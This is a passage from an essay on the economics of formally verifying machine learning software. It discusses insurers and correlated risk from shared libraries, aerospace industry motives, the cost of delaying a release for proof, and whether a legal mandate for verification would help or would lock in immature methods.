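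The Hartford company could do something like this for steam boilers because it insured many similar ones and knew how often they exploded. An AI insurer has little comparable history, and each retrained network may fail in new ways. The insurer would also struggle to estimate how much a particular proof reduces the risk.

Shared software creates another problem for insurers. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, an insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never see more than 25. If they all run the same library and it has a 1% chance each year of a serious fault, there will usually be no claims, but in about one year in a hundred there could be 1,000. Insurers find such losses harder to cover. They might therefore have the strongest reason to ask for proof in shared machine learning libraries, the kind of code that contained many of the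 errors Plumbline found.

### Customers and release dates

Some companies already have their own reasons to pay. In a presentation, Collins Aerospace (2019) asked why it should care about formal methods. It answered "maybe" on meeting certification objectives and "some, but not all" on eliminating tests. It gave cost as the "real reason", because formal methods could automate tedious reviews and tests and find defects before they caused rework or reached customers. Another presentation, *Injecting Formal Methods into the Mainstream* (2019), lists five arguments that Collins's engineers used. The first three were "It's better", "It's cheaper" and that competitors were doing it too. The presentation also lists "code words" for formal methods, such as "qualified tools", much as Amazon's engineers preferred to talk about "debugging designs".

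These slides promote formal methods and concern ordinary avionics software, which Collins had to review and test anyway. A machine learning team with few tests would save much less. Its customers could give the team another reason to verify its models by asking for proofs in their contracts, as RATP did, but few customers know enough to write the specification. A bank that buys a credit-scoring network could write one more easily than a person who subscribes to a chatbot.

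Delay can cost far more than the proof. If an update would bring in $500,000 a day, waiting ten days for a proof costs $5 million, over 80 times the $60,000 cost of proving the component. A team can avoid most of this delay for its training and loading code by verifying that code before or during training. But it can't verify the final weights until training ends, when the pressure to release is greatest. Teams therefore have more reason to verify their code than their network, even when the two proofs cost the same.

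### Would a mandate help?

One argument against requiring proof now is that the law would lock in immature methods. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found persistent problems with large models and little validation in the real world. A regulator acting quickly would probably choose local robustness, because it's the easiest property to specify. Developers of image classifiers might then have to use certified training, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a car's camera could satisfy the rule but recognise fewer pedestrians.

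Version B of DO-178, the aviation software standard, was built around tests, so Airbus had to negotiate to use unit proof instead. The next version came out nineteen years after version B. A law that required today's network verifiers could hold back better methods for just as long.

Someone has to fund the development of verification methods before they can mature. Users bear most of the losses from bugs, and a company that spends money on proof may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. A requirement that applied to both companies would remove that disadvantage. Demand from regulated industries also shapes research. Urban and Miné wrote in 2021 that the needs of carmakers and aircraft makers were driving most of the growing interest in verifying machine learning.

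Intel and RATP both paid for proof before any regulator required it. Intel faced the cost of replacing its chips, and RATP would have been held responsible for an accident on its own trains. The claim that nobody pays without a mandate is therefore too strong, though it is more convincing for companies whose users would bear most of the losses.

Urban and Miné attribute the success of formal methods in avionics to recognition by the authorities and effective tools. A mandate supplies only recognition, which certification credit can also supply without forcing anyone to use a tool that isn't ready. A regulator could start with small networks whose inputs have physical meanings, and accept a proof over a given range of inputs in place of the robustness tests for that range. Collins's networks for estimating the life of mechanical parts would be a sensible first case, because most verifiers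 can already handle them.
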